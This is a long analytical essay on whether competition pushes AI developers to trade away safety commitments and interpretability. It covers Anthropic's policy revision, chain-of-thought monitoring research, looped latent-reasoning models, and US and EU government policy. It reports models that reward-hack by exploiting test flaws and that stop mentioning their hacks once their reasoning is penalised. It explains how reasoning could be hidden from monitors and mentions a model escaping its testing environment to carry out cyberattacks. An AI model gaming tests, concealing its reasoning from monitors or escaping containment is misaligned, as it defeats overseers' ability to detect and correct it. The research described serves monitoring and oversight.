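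Of the cases so far, this one best meets the test for a developer trading away a requirement. Anthropic knew what the old rule required, expected it to be burdensome, decided to change it and gave competition as a reason at the time. But it rewrote the rule before the rule could stop anything, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced it to choose between pausing and losing, and it kept its existing safeguards.

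Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the policy's design. He argued that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a pause lasting years, everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that it has not. The test results were uncertain enough to allow this. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not say whether the biological risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to change the policy, but it also supports the claim that vetoes fail. A burdensome rule can lose its force without anyone openly defying it, because people interpret uncertain results in the way that lets work continue.

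### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied angrily to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to resist the Sirens. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said that people had relied on that promise when choosing careers. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. He also asked for examples of who had promised what.

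One commenter replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This applies to every voluntary framework, including OpenAI's. Such a rule can still make a company prepare earlier and embarrass it if it falls short, but it cannot make its leaders pause if they have decided that pausing would be a mistake.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. However, they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They added that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic must,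 by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, blamed the companies more directly. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, arguing that they had spent years stalling regulation instead of turning their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the laboratories helped create the competition and cannot excuse themselves by treating it simply as an outside force. Axios also noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so restraint can sometimes attract customers.

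### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), gave some support to Anthropic's stated reason. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

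On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had delayed general sales by about two months, and customers whose requests triggered the safeguards still got slightly worse service. The lost revenue is hard to estimate, partly because holding the model back also advertised how powerful it was.

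No threshold in Anthropic's policy required its leaders to restrain this valuable product. The February version covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI systems, and Williams and Freund had noticed that it no longer mentioned cyber operations. The leaders' decision to restrain the product anyway counts against the claim that concern about risk always gives way to commercial interest.

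But Anthropic may have been far enough ahead to wait. In the 2013 race model, the leading team can take as many precautions as its lead allows. Being seven months ahead of the trend suggests that a two-month delay was unlikely to have made Anthropic lose its position, though its lead over some rivals may have been shorter. A harder test would be whether a laboratory withholds a model when a competitor is about to sell an equally good one.

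Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was worried about what people could do with the model, which had nothing to do with explainability. A perfectly interpretable model with the same hacking ability would have been just as dangerous if misused. Fable 5 was still a black box when it went on sale in June.

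## 2024 to 2025: What it costs to keep a language model readable

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Writing out its reasoning made o1 much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and most of that reasoning was in ordinary language. For a time, the same change made models more capable and let their developers see more of how they reached an answer.

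### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as text, so the number of layers limits how much a model can work out before it has to write something. As an invented example, suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of reasoning, and a problem needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model runs out of layers after 100 steps, so it has to write down what it has found and start again from the first layer at least nine times. A real layer may do more or less than one step.

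Long reasoning therefore requires text, but the text doesn't have to be readable. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle give words meanings that nobody else can decode. In practice, models learn to write from a vast amount of human text and tend to keep using words as people do.

On easier problems, a model may write out reasoning that it could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from the need to write out reasoning on hard problems, because training could remove the habit much more easily. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and nobody knows how much of this reasoning they needed to write out. Some harmful actions may also need very little reasoning. Even on a hard task, a model could write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

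Korbak and colleagues describe several ways developers could lose readable reasoning, besides the drift that can come from rewarding only correct answers. A developer might train the reasoning text directly to make it shorter or less offensive. Training a model to give pleasant answers might also change its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. A new design might let the model do long reasoning without writing it out. Competition makes these changes more likely, because each could give a developer a cheaper, more presentable or more capable product.

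### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI let users see only a summary of o1's chain of thought. Its announcement, "Learning to Reason with LLMs" (September 2024), listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as factors in the decision. The competitive concern was reasonable, since a rival that collected enough of o1's reasoning could train its own model on it. OpenAI also said that it wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered for monitoring, and that it did not want to show users text it had not trained the model to make comply with its policies.

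Here competition reduced what outsiders could see without making the model any harder for OpenAI to understand. Hiding the text may even have helped keep it informative. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers publish chains of thought, because a company whose customers can read them will be tempted to train them to look safe. But outsiders then have to rely on the developer's account of what the reasoning contains.

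### The cost of leaving the text alone

In "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model asked to write a program might, for example, make the program quit before the tests run. A second model that reads the chain of thought can often catch this. Developers can then penalise the first model whenever the second one finds such a plan, but Baker and colleagues found that a model trained too hard in this way kept hacking and stopped writing about it. They argued that developers should leave the chain of thought untrained even if this means losing some performance, a loss they called a monitorability tax.

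Google later produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, which did not contribute to any Google product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

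Suppose that the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that hacking rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with it. Silent hacks would have more than quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while open hacks fell from 89 to 80. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would still have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

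Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Hacking became more common despite the penalty, so Google would probably have given up very little here by leaving the text alone. It would give up more where training the text improves a model, for instance by making its reasoning shorter and therefore cheaper to run.

A developer can also lose monitorability without knowing it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability that could help a model hide its reasons. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

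### A smaller model that thinks longer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a different trade-off for keeping reasoning readable. The researchers built 13 evaluations, spanning 24 test environments, in which one model monitors another and tries to work out facts about its behaviour. In some, they changed the problem, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that this had affected the answer. In others, experts listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. The rest concerned behaviour that the researchers could check independently, such as reward hacking.

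They scored the results with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of hacks and clears 80 percent of honest solutions scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every hack but clears no honest solutions, so it scores 0. A coin toss scores 0.25.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but there were weak spots, including very low monitorability in one environment that tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Two months earlier, Emmons and colleagues had also found high monitorability in several leading models on difficult benchmarks, using their measures of legibility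 and coverage. They warned that their method does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

The OpenAI researchers also found that models became easier to monitor when they thought for longer. Longer thinking usually makes a model more capable too, so developers who can afford it get both benefits. The two goals conflict when customers want quick, cheap answers. A large model can often give one with little written reasoning, because it does more computation internally for each token.

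OpenAI trained a series of models, varying the computation used for initial training by a factor of 100. It then trained them all to reason about mathematics, science and programming, and compared how easy they were to monitor at the same level of capability. In general, a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computation to answer.

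Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while a smaller one uses 1 unit per token but needs 15,000 tokens. The large model uses 10,000 units and the smaller one 15,000. By Jan Leike's proposed measure, the tax is 50 percent, five times the level he thought a competitive market might reject. These figures are invented, and the true tax depends on the models and the task. OpenAI also points out that the developer could have used the extra computation to make the large model think for longer, which would have given slightly better answers. It uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and this small loss of capability.

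The comparison leaves out waiting time, which may matter more to customers than computation. A model that writes fifteen times as many tokens will usually take longer to finish, even if it writes each one faster. The evidence is preliminary, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on problems that closely resembled the training problems, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar tasks.

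Some improvements cost much less. After a model had finished, the researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the model's reasoning before it replied. This made models easier to monitor, especially those that had thought only briefly at first. The replies alone helped less, because the reasoning revealed more than the replies did. A developer can ask such questions only in suspicious cases, so most customers would never have to pay or wait for them.

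The researchers also looked at two of OpenAI's large training runs and found that rewarding correct answers had not materially reduced monitorability. But Anwar and colleagues found that monitorability declined when they also rewarded brevity, and OpenAI lists limits on the length of reasoning among the pressures that could reduce it. If pressure to shorten reasoning is the main danger, the incentive to cut the cost of each answer may threaten readable reasoning more than the effort to make models more capable.

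### A language model built for people to read

A readable chain of thought doesn't show the computation behind each word. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make that computation readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every neuron connects to many others, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

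They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without hurting its performance. The circuit left for closing quotations had only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation is about to end, a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

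The circuit could do the task almost perfectly without the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuits, the models did much worse on the tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

Reading the circuits also helped the researchers find mistakes. One model had to decide whether a list in a program needed one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues saw that it averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, rather than counting them as a programmer would. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model write one closing bracket too few, and it did. Dense models of similar ability, which nobody could read, made the same mistake, so reading one model had exposed a flaw in others, as it had with the asthma rule in the pneumonia models.

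But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to use. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of between 9,900 and 99,900 percent. No company could use that much extra computation on a general product and keep its prices near a rival's. Gao and colleagues themselves think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones in capability. People also have to interpret the models, and each of the three circuits the team examined by hand took a researcher about a day.

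Better engineering could reduce the extra compute that readable models need. Training could be changed to leave fewer neurons unused, and software designed for sparse models could run them faster. Gao and colleagues also found that making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But they have so far struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they attribute part of the inefficiency to fundamental constraints.

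They therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained some sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A developer might build a sparse model for one important subject, such as deception, and keep selling the dense one. That would cost far less, but it would be an explanation after the fact, and the developer would have to check that it matched what the dense model did.

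### Recurrent depth

While some researchers were paying more for readable models, others were looking for a cheaper alternative to long written reasoning. In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, presented a model that passes the same text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The model has three parts, which Geiping and colleagues write as P, R and C:

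e = P(x)
s₀ = random numbers
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

P turns the text so far, x, into a set of internal numbers, e. R then runs in a loop. In each round, it takes e and the previous result and produces a new result, s. After r rounds, C turns the last result into p, the probability of each possible next token. The model produces no readable text between the first round and the last. Researchers call this latent reasoning because it happens in the model's internal numbers.

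In this model P has two layers, R has four and C has two. When R runs 32 times, the model's eight layers do the work of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Looping increases what researchers call opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without writing anything readable. In the earlier example, the 100-layer model had to write something at least nine times to complete 1,000 steps. If it could run its whole stack four times for each token, it would need to write only twice.

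Geiping and colleagues think it is wasteful to make a model put every thought into words. They hope that latent reasoning can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to verbalise, such as spatial reasoning. They trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 800 billion tokens. Its score on a set of difficult school science questions rose from 28 percent with 4 rounds of the loop to 38 percent with 32, although going from 16 rounds to 32 added only half a percentage point.

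The loop saves memory but not computation. Training the model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, so the fairest comparison in the published results is with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 that had also trained on 800 billion tokens.

| Test | Looped model, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
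| General knowledge (MMLU) | 31.4% | 59.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 23.2% | 17.7% |

The looped model outperformed the other model in mathematics and programming, but it did little better on the knowledge test than guessing, which scores 25 percent. The two models trained on different data, which may explain some of both differences.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with a pair of models called Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The researchers came from several universities and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They trained the models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens and normally ran the loop four times. On most benchmarks the models matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On a mathematics test, the smaller Ouro model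 scored 82.4 percent, while the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a leading open model, scored 59.6. On general knowledge, the same Ouro model scored 67.4 percent and Qwen3 scored 73.2.

Ouro's four rounds with 1.4 billion parameters take roughly 40 percent more computation per token than Qwen3's single pass with 4 billion. But Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and by a rough estimate (parameters times rounds times tokens), Ouro took less than half as much computation to train. That advantage may come partly from Ouro's training data, which included a lot of mathematics and code.

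A smaller experiment shows the effect of the loop more clearly. Zhu and colleagues trained tiny models to work out long arithmetic expressions without writing any intermediate steps. On the hardest version, a model with twelve separate layers was right 34.8 percent of the time, while a model that ran three layers four times, using the same amount of computation, was right 92.2 percent of the time. In another experiment, looping did not help models store more facts. The benefit seems to come from combining facts a model already has, the kind of work other models do in their chains of thought.

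Recurrent depth had limits in 2025. Versions of Ouro trained for reasoning usually did best with three to five rounds. The larger version solved 76.4 percent of a set of Olympiad problems with four rounds but only 39.3 percent with eight. Zhu and colleagues also failed to improve the models further with reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that had made o1 and its successors so capable, partly because the standard software for generating text quickly could not handle a model that varies its number of rounds. OpenAI still used recurrent depth in a commercial product, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

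The reasoning versions of Ouro still write a chain of thought, but looping lets them do more of their reasoning between one word and the next. Zhu and colleagues present the design as an improvement in safety. The models gave fewer harmful answers as the number of rounds increased, and their intermediate results agreed better with their final answers than a written chain of thought does. Those intermediate results may be a more faithful record of the model's reasoning than text, but they are long lists of numbers that people cannot read without a separate tool.

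For a developer choosing a design in 2025, readable circuits required at least a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary transformer. Looped models, which use recurrent depth, promised better reasoning at a smaller size. A developer could keep an ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought at no disadvantage at first, but would fall further behind as looped models improved.

### Amodei's race

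Developers can also keep the most capable design and try to understand it afterwards. This takes research money and time but does not have to make the model less capable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued for a much greater effort of this kind. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and feared that interpretability might lose.

The main obstacle, as Amodei saw it, was that most neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated words and concepts. A model can learn more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept across several neurons, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to separate more than 30 million concepts in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, so this was perhaps 3 percent of the total. Google DeepMind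 had lowered the priority of the same technique a month earlier, so the leading laboratories disagreed about how promising it was.

Amodei wanted to scan models for problems such as lying or seeking power, much as a doctor uses an MRI to examine a patient. In one Anthropic experiment, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This result is encouraging, although the teams knew in advance that the model had a flaw.

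He also expected competition to help. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and told rivals who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. He gave mortgage decisions as an example of a market where the law bars opaque models. That overstates the barrier, at least in the United States, where a lender may use a black box if the lender can give accurate reasons for refusing someone. But lenders would value a tool that reliably found those reasons, and its owner would profit from making models easier to understand.

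Amodei's last proposal was for the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on understanding their models before building much more powerful ones. He thought any slowdown would be practically impossible if both countries reached powerful AI at the same time. Caution also depends on having a lead in the 2013 race model.

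His own dates suggest that the lead would be too short. He expected reliable scans within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, at least three years earlier. Anthropic also had a more modest goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and a delay of a year or two would help much more with that.

A bigger difficulty is that individual companies would decide whether to use the country's lead to slow down. Keeping chips from China would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another. To use the lead this way, they would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Amodei asked only for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, because he thought it too early to require scans of models. Anthropic would also gain commercially if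 its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, although that does not make the argument wrong.

### Whether neurons are already readable

Understanding a finished model would take much less work if its neurons were less confusing than Amodei believed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026) that most of them are understandable as they are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, so a neuron may do one job when its value is above zero and another when it is below. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) gives this view some support. It found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

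If this also holds for the largest models, developers may be able to find the concepts a model uses by studying its neurons directly, without training an expensive sparse model or a sparse autoencoder.

However, knowing what each neuron does is only part of understanding a model. The circuit for closing quotations has 12 components. If each component of a similar circuit in a dense model had a 90 percent chance of being understandable, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all 12 would be about 28 percent. More complicated behaviour involves many more components, and a mistake might be in one of the confusing ones.

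A person also has to understand the connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether researchers could explain single weights, both in sparse models like Gao's and in dense ones. They could explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This is compatible with Cammarata's finding, because a neuron can have one clear function and still have thousands of connections that make no sense individually. Cammarata's finding may therefore make it easy to learn which concepts a dense model is using, while it remains hard to learn how the model gets from one concept to the next.

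Even a list of concepts could be useful to a developer who wants to know whether the concept of deceiving someone is active in a model. Anthropic already uses AI to label the concepts it finds, so AI can do much of the work. The work would leave the model's capabilities unchanged, so a developer who skipped it could not claim that a rival's better product had forced the decision.

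## 2016 to 2026: How governments weigh understanding against speed

The American armed forces spent several years asking for AI that their own staff could understand, because they doubted that anyone would use it in war otherwise. They did this even though the claim that whoever holds back will lose ought to be most convincing between states. A laboratory that fears a less careful rival can ask its government to regulate them both, but rival states have no higher authority that could do this.

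### What the Pentagon wanted to understand

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, four years after DARPA announced its programme on explainable AI. One is that AI must be traceable. Staff who work with a system need an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and its data sources and design must be open to audit. Nobody has to explain why the system gave a particular answer, so a team could comply while using a black box, provided it knew how the developers had built and tested the system.

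Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commission's summary of a chapter in its 2021 report, warns that AI systems which routinely fail or behave unpredictably will lose the support of military leaders, the staff who operate them, Congress and the public. A later Federation of American Scientists memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, describes this as a warning that such systems will "stall out". The commissioners wanted more federal money for interpretability research, so that users could better tell whether a system was working as intended.

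If the commissioners were right, competition between states would favour AI that people understand, because an army that trusted its systems would use them sooner. But they were writing about systems that often go wrong. A black box that usually works can spread without anyone understanding it. By January 2026, the Pentagon planned to give leading commercial models to all three million of its civilian and military staff.

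The memo's author proposed that federal agencies prefer more interpretable AI for high-stakes uses by counting the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque system costs $100 million, an interpretable one costs $115 million, and a serious hidden fault would cost $400 million. If the chance of such a fault is 10 percent for the opaque system and 5 percent for the interpretable one, adding the expected loss brings their costs to $140 million and $135 million, so the agency should buy the interpretable system. Real probabilities would be hard to get, and the author conceded that ranking systems by interpretability was still difficult.

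### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, but added that safety still mattered.

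The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be transparent, safe and trustworthy. China signed it. The declaration was not binding, so the American refusal suggests the administration's priorities but did not change what companies had to do.

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan the administration published in July 2025, promoted faster development and fewer rules. It also treated poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to winning. It says that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. The commission had made the same argument in 2021, before the change of government.

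The plan recommended a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability, but set no budget for it and did not make interpretability a condition of selling AI to the government. A government can support such research without slowing companies down, since they keep releasing models while researchers try to explain them.

### The memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy was one of three memos issued that day, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, describes as a "wartime-speed" agenda.

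Hegseth did not define alignment. In a strategy for AI, he probably meant the word in its technical sense, which would mean he was accepting some risk that military AI would do things nobody wanted. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, though, so he could conceivably have meant agreement among its many offices. Either way, he gave no estimate of the two risks he was comparing.

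Hegseth's instructions are clearer. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's existing guidance on AI must conform to the memo. He did not mention the 2020 principles, and the word "interpretable" appears only once, in a description of a project on deterrence.

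A month is long enough to run many tests on a model but too short to understand one with current methods. Even in the tiny models that OpenAI built to be readable, a researcher needed about a day per circuit. In the hypothetical purchase above, if the interpretable system's developer needed six months to match each new model, the system would fail a primary criterion under the 30-day rule, however low its expected cost.

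Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This slightly overstates the problem, because Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's impact on missions, and a model that often gave bad advice should do poorly on those. But both kinds of measure could easily miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

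Hegseth had already weakened one safeguard against such faults. In May 2025 he ordered the office that independently tests weapons to cut its staff by about half. A military that adopts black boxes faster and tests them less gives up some trustworthiness as well as understanding. But Hegseth's stated reason for the cut was efficiency rather than a Chinese lead, and he said it would save $300 million a year.

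Congress was more cautious. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill both required the secretary to develop governance frameworks for AI and set up teams to assess and oversee models. Hegseth's board could not waive these requirements if they became law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

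Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused to accept limits on lawful uses. In February 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

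Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic, which had held back, therefore lost this customer to a rival. The case is weaker evidence about competition between states, because the government was enforcing its own contract terms and a Chinese advance had not forced it to punish a supplier.

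Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

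The dispute was about who controls a model, and neither side asked for a more understandable one. But Claude's opacity probably made the Pentagon's fear harder to dispel. A scorecard's buyer can compare every weight in a new version with the old one. Nobody can usefully do that with Claude, so the Pentagon would have struggled to rule out a change that appeared only during a particular kind of mission. The commissioners of 2021 expected such worries to make the government demand AI it could understand. Instead, the Pentagon dropped the supplier and turned to another company's opaque model.

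### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

The same administration has also held AI back. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that industry leaders talked the president out of one order in May 2026. In June he issued another, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement ("The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System," Lawfare, October 2026).

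On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

The United States used export controls to keep some of its best AI off the market for 19 days. A state that believed any pause would hand victory to its rival would not be expected to do this. However, export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so officials may have thought they were protecting the American lead. The episode also had little to do with explainability, since the models were just as opaque when they returned to the market.

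Outsiders cannot tell whether the government reviews how models work or only what they do. In November, The Information reported that officials would not release information about the government's AI testing framework ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump's statements have been much less cautious than his government's actions in June. In late July, after an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and carried out thousands of cyberattacks, he said he was considering controls. He also said the United States led China "by a lot" and that he did not want restrictions to put the country in second place (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

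In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and other company leaders agreed. Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins." He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "smart president" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies considered the warnings overblown or self-serving.

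These remarks are good evidence that the president accepts the competitive argument, but not that the argument is correct. They are also in tension with each other, because if the United States leads by a lot, it can show some restraint without falling into second place.

Trump has not rejected every safeguard. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that he is among those who point to companies' civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. Holding companies liable does not require an agreement with China, but a court has to establish who caused the damage, which may be harder when nobody can explain what a model did.

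Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could perhaps read the models' reasoning that companies hide from customers, but this would help only if that reasoning remained informative.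 Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

### Europe's duty to make systems interpretable

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, made transparency a legal duty. It applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. The transparency requirement changed during negotiations over the law.

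| Version | What developers owe the organisations using a system | What people affected by a decision can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Enough transparency to interpret its output and use it properly | No right to an explanation under the Act |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Every available technical means of making its output interpretable, in line with the state of the art | An explanation of the decision |
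| Final Act, 2024 | Enough transparency to interpret its output and use it properly | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Parliament's version might have required a developer to show why it had not used a more interpretable design. A company can probably meet the duty in the final Act with a black box and a good explanation after the fact. But the negotiators also agreed to give individuals a right to an explanation, which the Commission had not proposed.

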